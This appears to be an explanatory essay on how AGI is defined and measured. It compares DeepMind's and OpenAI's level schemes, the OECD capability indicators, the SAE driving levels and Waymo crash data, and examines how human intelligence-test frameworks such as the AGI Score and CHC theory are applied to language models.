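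Comparing machines with skilled adults avoids overstating their ability, but it makes Competent AGI more demanding than it sounds. Such a system would have to match the median lawyer at law, the median programmer at programming and the median translator at translation, which no single person can do. Genewein and colleagues equate AGI with this level but omit the word "skilled", describing it as median human performance and as roughly the intelligence of one person, which is a much lower standard. DeepMind's later test protocol, by Burnell and colleagues, uses yet another group, educated adults in general, so a percentile from it can't be converted directly into a level on the grid. The standard is lower still if the sample includes people of all ages and states of health, because it then contains babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, as Romero and colleagues point out.

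### Order without distance

Percentiles give only rank order, so the levels are not evenly spaced in skill. A system that rises from the 51st percentile to the 89th stays Competent, and one more percentile point makes it Expert. If skill among practitioners follows a bell curve, the threshold for Competent is at the average, Expert is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and Exceptional is 2.33 above it.

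The Superhuman threshold rises with the number of people who practise a skill. If ability is normally distributed, the best of 100 practitioners is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. A machine can therefore be Superhuman at an obscure craft with a much smaller lead over the typical practitioner than it would need in chess.

Above that threshold, the grid does not distinguish between systems of different strength. AlphaZero and Stockfish share the top cell for narrow systems, although DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero had won 155 games, lost 6 and drawn the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. Both programs beat every human player, so they could be ranked by playing each other but not by comparing them with people.

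Genewein and colleagues extend the top of the scale by comparing AI with a large group of experts. To count as superintelligence, a system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and must do so perhaps ten times faster. This separates a system that beats any individual from one that beats a whole research field. But nobody can run the comparison, and it still couldn't rank two systems that both passed.

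### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI drew up a different ladder. In July 2024 Bloomberg, in *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving*, reported that the company had shown its employees five levels, which its executives and senior leaders had devised and still regarded as a work in progress:

1. Chatbots, which hold conversations.
2. Reasoners, which solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools.
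3. Agents, which can spend several days taking actions for a user.
4. Innovators, which come up with new inventions or ideas.
5. Organizations, which do the work of a whole organization.

OpenAI's leaders placed the company at the first level and close to the second. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that the list doesn't mention AGI, so it isn't clear which level would count as AGI. Axios, in *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024), suspected that phrases like "human-level problem solving" would be just as hard to define as AGI. OpenAI's second level does at least specify a level of education and rule out tools, unlike the DeepMind grid.

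The larger problem with OpenAI's levels is their order. DeepMind's grid ranks performance by percentile, so anyone above the 99th percentile at a task is also above the 50th. OpenAI's levels name different activities, and people don't master them in that sequence. Many adults can organize a house move over several days, but few have a doctorate. A taxi firm or a grocery shop may do well without employing anyone who has a doctorate or has invented anything. A machine could likewise run a simple business before it could do original science, and OpenAI's scale has no level for such a machine.

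The list has held up better as a forecast of what AI companies would build. Genewein and colleagues mention two feats from 2026 that fit the third and fourth descriptions: moving Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, to another programming language in under two weeks, and proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. But even if companies build things in the order listed, each step isn't necessarily harder than the last.

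OpenAI's levels also mix ability with independence, since an agent differs from a reasoner partly in how long it works alone. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but people can still choose a lower one, for example when a student needs to practise without help.

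### Scoring the definitions

Because so many definitions of AGI are in use, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, graded them on whether independent judges could use each one to settle publicly whether a given system is AGI. The five criteria are whether the definition gives a usable test, requires breadth, states what role autonomy plays, specifies the standard or group for comparison, and keeps a stable meaning over time. Each definition gets a low, partial or high mark on each criterion, with no total.

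| Definition based on | Test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching or exceeding human performance | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Economic value (OpenAI) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Human cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
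| Efficiency of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

A definition based on matching human performance is the weakest because whoever claims that a system is AGI can choose the tasks and the humans afterwards. One example is the claim that a model is AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues also use a well-educated adult as the standard, but they require a model to match that adult across the whole range of mental abilities, and the models they tested in 2025 fell short.

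Aguilera Briones grants that the performance definition has a practical defence. If a system does expert-quality work across a wide range of paid mental jobs, demanding further proof of generality can look like a metaphysical objection to an obvious fact. Supporters can also argue that stricter definitions require the wrong things, such as human-like memory or skill at artificial puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition should have authority, but replies that performance is only as general as the tasks someone chose.

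That reply is right about loosely worded claims, but the low marks partly reflect the wording that Aguilera Briones chose to grade, a composite of common formulations that no single author proposed. A performance definition with a published task list, a named group of people and a rule for revisions would score better on most criteria. The high mark for breadth given to Levels of AGI looks generous, since Levels of AGI doesn't fix the task list either. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone and says that nobody has yet checked whether other judges would agree.

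The framework also includes an ungraded audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change it. OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft shows why these questions matter. Under the terms in force from 2019, OpenAI reportedly decided for itself whether it had reached AGI, and Goldman notes that Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they changed the terms again so that the remaining payments no longer depended on technological milestones.

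## The OECD capability indicators and the levels of driving automation

AI companies have money at stake in how people define and measure AGI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organization of 38 mostly wealthy countries, has no AI models to sell. It has also spent 25 years comparing the abilities of 15-year-olds through its PISA study. In June 2025 it published a trial version of its AI Capability Indicators. In *From PISA to AI*, the project team hopes that the indicators will lead to "a PISA for AI".

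The indicators are nine five-level scales for language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge (with learning and memory), vision, manipulation, and robotic intelligence. Manipulation means handling objects, and robotic intelligence means acting independently in the physical world. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a level 5 system can do everything the human ability includes.

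### How the OECD built the scales

Specialists in each ability wrote the scales. Yvette Graham, Arthur Graesser and Swen Ribeiro wrote the one for language, fourteen people wrote the one for social interaction, and Elena Messina alone wrote the one for manipulation. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* (2025), the work took five years and involved a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts. Another 25 researchers reviewed the results in late 2024. Ideally, people and machines would have taken the same formal tests, but many abilities have no such test, so the experts used their own judgment for those.

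The evidence is much stronger for some scales than for others. The OECD experts could draw on thousands of language tests. For vision, they examined 120 applications and collected opinions on 32 component skills from the research literature, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT. Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but no benchmark that fully covered the top two levels. Christian Lebiere, who wrote the knowledge scale, placed systems on it by analysing their design, because the performance measures he proposed did not exist yet. A knowledge rating therefore depends partly on how a system works, which the DeepMind researchers had tried to avoid in their levels.

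According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* (2025), an AI system reaches a level when it "consistently and reliably" shows most of what the scale describes at that level. The OECD doesn't translate this into a success rate. Its chapter on method also gives a stricter version, in which a rating means that AI can reproduce *all* aspects of the capability up to that level. Under the stricter version, large language models would have been rated at level 2 for language instead of level 3. The experts put them at level 3 because they had most of that level's other features, even though they reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along.

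### Language and manipulation, level by level

| Level | Language | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in written text in one language, without knowledge or reasoning. Example: keyword search | Moves rigid, simple objects along preset paths in a tidy space. Example: putting cereal boxes into cases |
| 2 | Produces grammatical language and solves basic problems, using one body of text and two modes, such as speech and writing. Example: analysing sentence structure | Handles varied shapes and some pliable materials, placed at random within a set area with little or moderate clutter. Example: putting toy blocks into a container |
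| 3 | Gets meanings right reliably, with broad knowledge, some logic and social reasoning, and a variety of languages. Example: scoring essays | Picks out objects in moderate clutter, including shiny or slippery ones, under moderate time limits. Example: setting a table |
| 4 | Interprets context, uses web-scale knowledge, and handles all modes and some languages with little training data. Example: dialogue | Finds partly hidden objects, works in tight spaces, and handles soft objects and moving parts, but less efficiently than a person. Example: unloading a dishwasher |
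| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically with up-to-date knowledge, learns continuously, and picks up any language from a small dataset. Example: describing video | Works anywhere with a skilled person's speed and precision, turns objects quickly in the hand, and refuses tasks beyond its ability. Example: helping someone dress |

The manipulation scale is fairly easy to apply, because each step mostly makes the surroundings messier, the objects more awkward or the time allowed shorter. The language scale, by contrast, combines meaning, modes such as speech and text, number of languages, knowledge, reasoning and learning. A model that writes funny, well-judged prose in fifty languages but learns nothing after its release has some features of level 5 but lacks some features of lower levels. Level 5 also exceeds human ability in one respect, since no adult can learn an arbitrary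 language on the fly from a small dataset.

The human standard also varies across the scales. Level 5 in manipulation means matching a skilled person. In creativity, level 4 corresponds to the general population and level 5 to world-class creators. The OECD lists this inconsistency among the problems it still has to fix.

### The ratings

The ratings describe the best AI systems of November 2024.

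| Ability | Level | Systems that earned it | What they lacked for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models | Sound reasoning, factual reliability |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | Good social perception (GPT-4o), problem solving (AIBO) |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning programs | Reliable handling of problems stated in everyday words |
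| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Intention, self-assessment, adaptability |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Judging their own knowledge, using unfamiliar information |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | Learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Specialized vision systems | Coping with large changes in lighting and objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Factory robot arms | Coping with clutter, change and varied objects |
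| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Multi-step tasks, reliable work with people |

No single machine has this profile, because each rating comes from the kind of system that did best on that scale. The 3 for creativity comes from AlphaZero, while the experts put language models at 2. The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. If that benchmark is taken literally, nine specialized machines could meet it together without any of them being general, so it would need to require that one system reach level 5 on every scale.

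The experts put what AI had already achieved in the lower levels and what remained in the upper ones, so the ratings were bound to fall near the middle. A rating of 2 or 3 therefore doesn't mean that AI is about halfway to human ability. On many level 1 tasks, machines are far faster and more accurate than people.

A level on the problem-solving scale may reveal little about how hard a problem is. Level 2 covers mathematical problems stated in a field's usual technical terms, and level 3 covers problems stated in everyday language. An internal OpenAI model's 2026 proof about the equations of fluid flow addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Mathematicians state that problem in standard notation, so the proof fits level 2, while a school exercise about two trains fits level 3. The OECD experts chose this order because machines used to be bad at turning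 everyday situations into equations. But their scale does not distinguish a textbook exercise from a problem that mathematicians have worked on for generations.

The OECD planned to update the ratings in early 2026, but its publication list for the project, which runs to May 2026, includes no revised ratings. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD paper from February, still used the 2024 ratings. In May the OECD published a measure of occupations' exposure to AI that compares the abilities jobs require with the same nine indicators.

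### Robotics results from 2026

The old rating for manipulation is less out of date. Robots in 2026 could do some of what level 3 describes, though seldom reliably. In *Dexterous Point Policy* (2026), a robot hand that had learned from human demonstrations picked up and placed objects successfully in 81.7% of attempts. The rate was 80.0% with several objects on the table and 76.7% with unfamiliar ones. Clutter and unfamiliar objects made little difference, as level 3 requires, but a robot that fails one time in five is hardly consistent. At that rate, a robot putting away 20 dishes without second attempts would have about a 1% chance of finishing without a mistake. To have an even chance, it would need to succeed with each dish about 97% of the time.

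Performance fell more steeply in other tests as conditions became harder. *ManipScope* (2026) compared twelve robot control programs at three levels of difficulty, and all twelve did worse at the third than at the first. The best score was 67% at the first level, 44% at the second and 26% at the third. In *X2Real* (2026), a set of simulated tests, one program succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions similar to its training and 34.3% under unfamiliar ones.

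Robots' success rates don't closely follow the order of the OECD scale. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested control programs on arrangements of objects that nobody had used to develop the programs. After a round of improvement, the programs poured liquid into a cup in every trial and folded clothes in 59% of trials, but they made toast in only 29% and inserted a key in 18%. The OECD scale places soft materials such as cloth mainly at its upper levels, but inserting a rigid key was harder than folding clothes because a key has to fit exactly.

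General-purpose AI models can also control robots, with very uneven results. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, succeeded in 92.1% of 800 attempts in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026). People scored 90.5% on the same tasks, but they used a different interface, so the comparison is rough. Although these tasks use a robot arm, they mainly test memory, such as how often the robot has done something or where an object went. *HandsOn* (2026) tested dexterity instead, and there GPT-6 succeeded in 29 of 660 simulated trials, or 4.4%. It never managed to hammer in a nail or flip a sponge. The testers stopped 260 trials because the model had used up its allowance of calls, but even without those its success rate would be only 7%.

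### What the driving levels record

Engineers use a different kind of scale for automated cars. SAE International, an engineering association, first published its standard J3016 in 2014 and last revised it in 2021. The standard divides driving into parts and defines six levels by who is responsible for each part.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system reaches its limits | Where the system works |
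|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 No automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 Driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 Partial | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 Conditional | System | System | Driver, when the system asks | Limited conditions |
| 4 High | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 Full | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

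Adaptive cruise control is Level 1, because it controls speed while the driver steers. A system that controls both speed and steering is Level 2 if the driver must keep watching the road. A driverless taxi that operates only in certain cities is Level 4.

J3016 doesn't specify how well a car must drive. Manufacturers assign a level based on what they designed the system to do, and nobody has to measure its performance. A driverless taxi that crashed every week would still be Level 4, and a Level 2 car with an attentive driver would be safer. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 requires a system to drive in more places, but not to drive better in any of them. The levels are useful mainly for establishing who must watch the road, and drivers who mistake a higher level for greater skill may stop watching too soon.

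### Waymo's crash rates

Crash statistics show how well an automated car drives. Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with no one in the driver's seat. Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) compared the taxis' crash rates with those of human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The data run to January 2025, and the crashes come from reports Waymo must file with the US road safety regulator.

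Waymo's cars were in 96% fewer injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have been over the same distance (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). The reduction was 91% for intersection collisions in which an airbag inflated. The cars also had 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians and 82% fewer involving cyclists. They did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven types of crash studied.

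The researchers based the human baseline on police records for the areas where Waymo operates, rather than a national average, because city streets have more crashes per mile than motorways. They counted only similar vehicles and roads, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo's cars drive most. They also corrected for crashes that never reach the police, since Waymo has to report even minor ones. An estimated 32% of US injury crashes go unreported, so the correction multiplies the human rate by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. This favours Waymo, but without it the 96% reduction would still be about 94%, and the 82% reduction about 74%.

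Waymo's own staff did the study, and the human drivers include drunk and exhausted ones, so beating the average doesn't mean beating a careful, sober driver. The study also covers too few miles to compare deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill no more people per mile than US drivers do.

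The crash rate measures depth of performance well, since it has a true zero and a human baseline from similar roads. But it covers only driving, and a driverless taxi doesn't fit neatly into any one level of the OECD's robotic intelligence scale. It travels among strangers in changing traffic, which exceeds the scale's description of a level 2 robot, and the OECD gives high-performance driving in diverse environments as an example of level 5. But level 5 also requires a robot to make sense of vague instructions and perform several complex tasks, while a driverless taxi can only drive.

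### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving things and moving around. He explained this, now known as Moravec's paradox, by evolution. Animals have been improving at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so these skills feel effortless to us although they require enormous processing. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard because they are not very good at it.

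According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), the same model had to control a body and sit down, and it failed in every trial. It found the target in six trials, and in five it came within 20 centimetres and tried to sit.

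This is a problem for any scale that runs from a toddler's abilities to a professor's. GPT-6 Astra would rate near the bottom if a machine must master each level before the next, and near the top if only its highest achievement counts. Neither rating would help predict what else it can do. Such predictions usually work for people, because almost every professor learned to sit down long before learning algebra.

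The OECD avoids part of this problem by ordering tasks by their difficulty for AI instead of for people. But nobody knows in advance which tasks will be difficult for AI. For example, the OECD's experts disagreed about when AI would stop inventing facts. On the knowledge scale, this happens at level 5, while on the metacognition scale, systems can critically evaluate their own knowledge at level 3. Such scales need revising whenever AI progresses in an unexpected order.

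Moravec's paradox doesn't always hold, however. Its famous examples leave out tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as adding small numbers, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting wars. Recognizing objects in photographs was once a standard example of a task that was easy only for people, but computers became good at it in the 2010s, once they had millions of labelled pictures to learn from. Robots may improve in a similar way once they have enough good training data. Hobbs and colleagues list the shortage of such data among the main obstacles to physical skill, along with unfamiliar environments and long sequences of actions. If data are the main obstacle, the gap could close much faster than Moravec's explanation suggests.

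### Does physical ability belong in general capability?

Whether a future system counts as AGI could depend on whether the definition includes motor skill. In the fastest of the OECD paper's four main scenarios for 2030, AI reaches level 5 in seven abilities but only level 4 in manipulation and robotic intelligence. Hobbs and colleagues reserve the term AGI for a variant with level 5 in all nine. The main scenario could already qualify under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which leaves out motor skill.

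The usual reason for leaving physical skills out is that people don't need them to be intelligent. Stephen Hawking could barely move for much of his life, and this didn't make him less intelligent. Physical tasks also test the robot's body along with the AI, since a robot with an excellent control program will still drop plates if its gripper is worn. Physical tests are slow and expensive, and their results are hard to compare because laboratories use different robots. An AI that could do most scientific research would also be very important even if it couldn't fix a tap, and governments might react to it too late if the definition of AGI required physical skills.

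Supporters of including them can reply that handling objects is partly a mental skill. Messina's scale counts perception and planning, as well as movement, as parts of manipulation. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Most of the difficulty lies in finding the kitchen, working out how to use the coffee machine and coping when the filters have run out. The comparison with Hawking is also imperfect, because he lacked the use of his muscles, whereas many robots have adequate limbs but lack the skill to use them.

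Experiments can separate the limits of a robot's hardware from those of its software. In 2024 Stanford researchers showed that a person controlling a two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA from behind could cook a meal with it. The robot's body was therefore good enough for the task, and any program that fails at the same task with the same robot falls short in perception or control. Comparing programs with human operators would answer the complaint that physical tests only measure hardware, provided that both got the same cameras and controls.

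The case for including physical tasks is stronger when the question is what a machine can do, since nurses, cooks and electricians all work with their hands. Harnad included such tasks in his robotic version of the Turing test for a similar reason. But averaging all nine OECD levels would hide the difference between a system that can do office work and one that can also care for a patient at home. Reporting mental and physical results separately would show that difference, and people who disagree about what AGI means could still use both.

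## Human intelligence tests applied to AI

Psychologists have measured people's mental abilities for more than a century, and two recent frameworks use their findings to measure machines. The AGI Score, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, adapts human intelligence tests and gives an AI system a single percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. Google DeepMind's cognitive framework followed in March 2026 and produces a profile of ten percentiles without a total. Both rest on the assumption that categories developed by studying people also suit machines.

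### The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory

The AGI Score takes its categories from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which nearly all major intelligence tests now follow to some degree. The theory comes from *factor analysis*, a statistical method used to look for a few hidden causes behind many test scores.

Suppose a large group of people takes two verbal tests (vocabulary and reading) and two spatial tests (mentally rotating shapes and copying block patterns). The two verbal tests correlate at 0.7, as do the two spatial tests, but each verbal test correlates at only 0.3 with each spatial test. A single common cause can't produce this pattern, so there must be at least two, say verbal ability and spatial ability. In the simplest model that fits, each test has a loading of about 0.84 on its own ability (0.84 × 0.84 ≈ 0.7), and the two abilities correlate at about 0.43 (0.7 × 0.43 ≈ 0.3).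 Psychologists usually explain the correlation between the abilities by a more general factor that influences both.

Charles Spearman proposed a general factor of intelligence, *g*, in 1904. Raymond Cattell later split it into fluid intelligence, the capacity to solve new problems without relying on earlier knowledge, and crystallized intelligence, the knowledge and skill gained from learning and experience. John Horn added more abilities, and in 1993 John Carroll reanalysed more than 400 test datasets and arranged the results in three layers. The combined theory has *g* at the top, broad abilities such as memory and visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Fluid reasoning, for example, divides into deductive, inductive and quantitative reasoning, as *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains.

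The factors derived from human intelligence tests summarize how scores differ between people, so they don't capture an ability that hardly varies. Nearly everyone has two legs, so a factor analysis of runners would never identify legs as a cause of speed, although nobody could run without them. Intelligence factors could likewise miss mental abilities that all healthy people share but a machine lacks.

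The theory also covers more than the AGI Score. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists smell, touch and bodily movement among the theory's abilities, and *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) argues that a system without sensory and motor abilities falls short of the full human range. The AGI Score leaves out movement and touch, which is a defensible choice but doesn't follow from the theory.

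### How the AGI Score turns tests into points

The AGI Score covers ten abilities, each worth ten points. Kevin McGrew, one of the psychologists who developed the combined CHC theory, is among its authors. The test consists of task descriptions, with examples and some pass marks, instead of a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand, but two graders may reach different totals.

The induction item, for example, converts percentiles into a score of up to four points. It uses Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker works out the rule behind a grid of figures and chooses the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of these puzzles, each in a text version and an image version. For each format, they average the system's percentiles relative to a human population across the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points,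 an average from the 50th up to the 90th earns one, and anything higher earns two.

A model at the 84th and 94th percentiles on the two sets of worded puzzles averages 89 and gets one point. Reaching the 86th percentile on the first set would raise its average to 90 and give it two points, but raising its average from 50 to 89 would add no points.

Most other items have pass marks that don't depend on a percentile. A score of four out of six on an essay from the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants, is enough for full marks in writing. To earn the point for adaptation, a system must sort cards by an unstated rule that changes without warning and make fewer than 15 errors. The total therefore combines norm-referenced and criterion-referenced scores.

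Full marks also require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. For science, the proposed evidence is the top grade in two subjects on Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. That grade often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam. Mathematics includes competition algebra and multivariable calculus, and induction requires the 90th percentile. A historian who has forgotten calculus is a well-educated adult but would not score 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% describes a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list. They do not report a total for any real person, so it is unclear what a typical graduate would score. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind similarly complain that existing attempts to measure progress toward AGI lack robust comparisons with human performance.

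### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models for their 2025 paper.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a product manual | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition algebra problems | 4 | 10 |
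| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a grid of figures | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Work out which flat pattern folds into a given cube | 0 | 4 |
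| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points in the first three rows, where learning from huge amounts of text helps most. Ten of the 30 points it gained over GPT-4 came from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested could not handle images or sound.

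Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. This ability is tested in a new session, after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience, with external tools switched off. Both models also scored zero out of four for avoiding invented facts. To earn those points, a model must invent answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in the SimpleQA test, without searching the internet. There is no partial credit, so a model that invents answers to 6% of the questions scores zero, as does one that invents answers to 60%.

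Hendrycks and colleagues turn tools off because they think a model can use strengths in one area to hide weaknesses in another, which they call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can reread a whole project each time it starts work, and one with unreliable recall can look facts up. They argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and eventually fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. But people also keep diaries and use search engines, so an employer may not care whether an AI assistant remembers a client's preferences or reads them from a file. The zero for lasting memory is informative about the model by itself but may be misleading about a product built around it.

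In August 2026 the project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is the score of a 2025 model and is weak evidence about later ones. GPT-5 already has all ten points for mathematics, so newer models can't score higher there even if they are better at it.

### Other ways of adding up the scores

GPT-5's total of 57 is a plain average of its scores on ten abilities, so full marks in mathematics offset a zero in long-term memory. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would be zero because of that one score.

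Fourati calculated a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, using an earlier version of the scores that added up to 58%. The mean is above zero only because Fourati replaced the zero score with a millionth of full marks. This replacement value is arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on it. With ten abilities, a value a thousand times smaller would halve the mean.

If GPT-5 earned one point out of ten for long-term memory storage, its plain average would rise from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 49%. Neither change is a sensible measure of how much more useful the model would be.

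Fourati's preferred measure averages the results over a range of rules, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Fourati supports it by pointing out that GPT-5 solved only about 10% to 18% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, which is closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because there is no reason why a share of puzzles solved should match a score that combines ten abilities.

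The plain average also depends on how finely the list divides each ability. General knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics would all count as crystallized intelligence in Cattell's original sense. If we merge them into one ability and weight the resulting eight equally, GPT-5's score falls from 57% to 47% and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable.

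### DeepMind's cognitive framework

The DeepMind framework does not give a total score. It divides cognition into eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning and resisting impulses. Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. The framework leaves out speed because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, although Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure it separately. Removing speed from the AGI Score would give GPT-5 an average of 60% on the other nine parts.

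The list draws on brain imaging, experiments and studies of patients as well as on test scores. Studies of patients help distinguish abilities that all healthy people share, because an injury can remove one and leave the others intact. After an operation in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting new memories of facts and events, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests. Cases like his show that storing memories is separate from knowing and reasoning, and GPT-5's scores show the same separation.

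Testing has three stages. First, the AI system attempts many tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, and an independent party should check both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also be *held out*, meaning that nobody has published them and the system can't have seen them in training. Next, adults with at least an upper secondary education attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, testers calculate what percentage of these adults the system outperforms on each ability.

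Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median on any of the ten faculties probably can't do some things that most people can. A system above the median on all ten should cope well in many real situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample at everything. They would want further checks before drawing conclusions from this last result.

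If human scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, about one person in eleven scores above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, about one in a thousand would. A system with this profile would therefore be more evenly capable than most people.

Burnell and colleagues would also test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users never interact with the model on its own. An assistant that keeps notes between sessions could therefore get credit for memory that wouldn't count toward its AGI Score. The drawback is that the same model looks more intelligent in a better *harness*, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Tools can also change what a test measures. If a system can search the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. Burnell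 and colleagues would give people the same tools, which makes the comparison fairer, but the quiz still wouldn't test memory.

The framework paper does not score any real system, and its example profiles are hypothetical. Many of the necessary tests did not exist when it came out. DeepMind therefore offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, with entries due by April 16, 2026 and results promised for June 1. According to *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an account by one entrant, the organizers were concerned that existing general benchmarks mix recall with reasoning.

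### Do human categories fit language models?

Researchers can check the categories by running factor analysis on models instead of people. Ryan Burnell, later the lead author of DeepMind's framework, and colleagues did this in 2023 with test results from 29 language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) recounts that they found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modelling (predicting text) and reasoning. The three-factor model fitted the data poorly, scoring 0.70 on a standard index for which researchers usually want at least 0.90. Burnell and colleagues attributed the poor fit to the small sample.

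David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tested the CHC categories more directly in 2024. They took 591 models from a public leaderboard and assigned its tests to human abilities, including fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. The scores did not group by those abilities, but they fitted well to a structure with one general factor, which accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and a smaller factor that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

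Later studies also point to a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* put the figure at 90% for its core set of tests. In people, the general factor, g, usually accounts for about 40% to 50%. Language models therefore seem to have a stronger general factor than humans, with less sign of separate abilities beneath it.

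A general factor among models may partly reflect their size. Suppose half of a sample are small models, which average 20 points in both arithmetic and French, and half are large models, which average 80 in both. Within each group, scores in each subject have a standard deviation of 10, and the two subjects are uncorrelated. Across the whole sample, they still correlate at 0.9. Similarly, among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size would correlate with vocabulary. Intelligence tests avoid this problem by comparing children with others of the same age.

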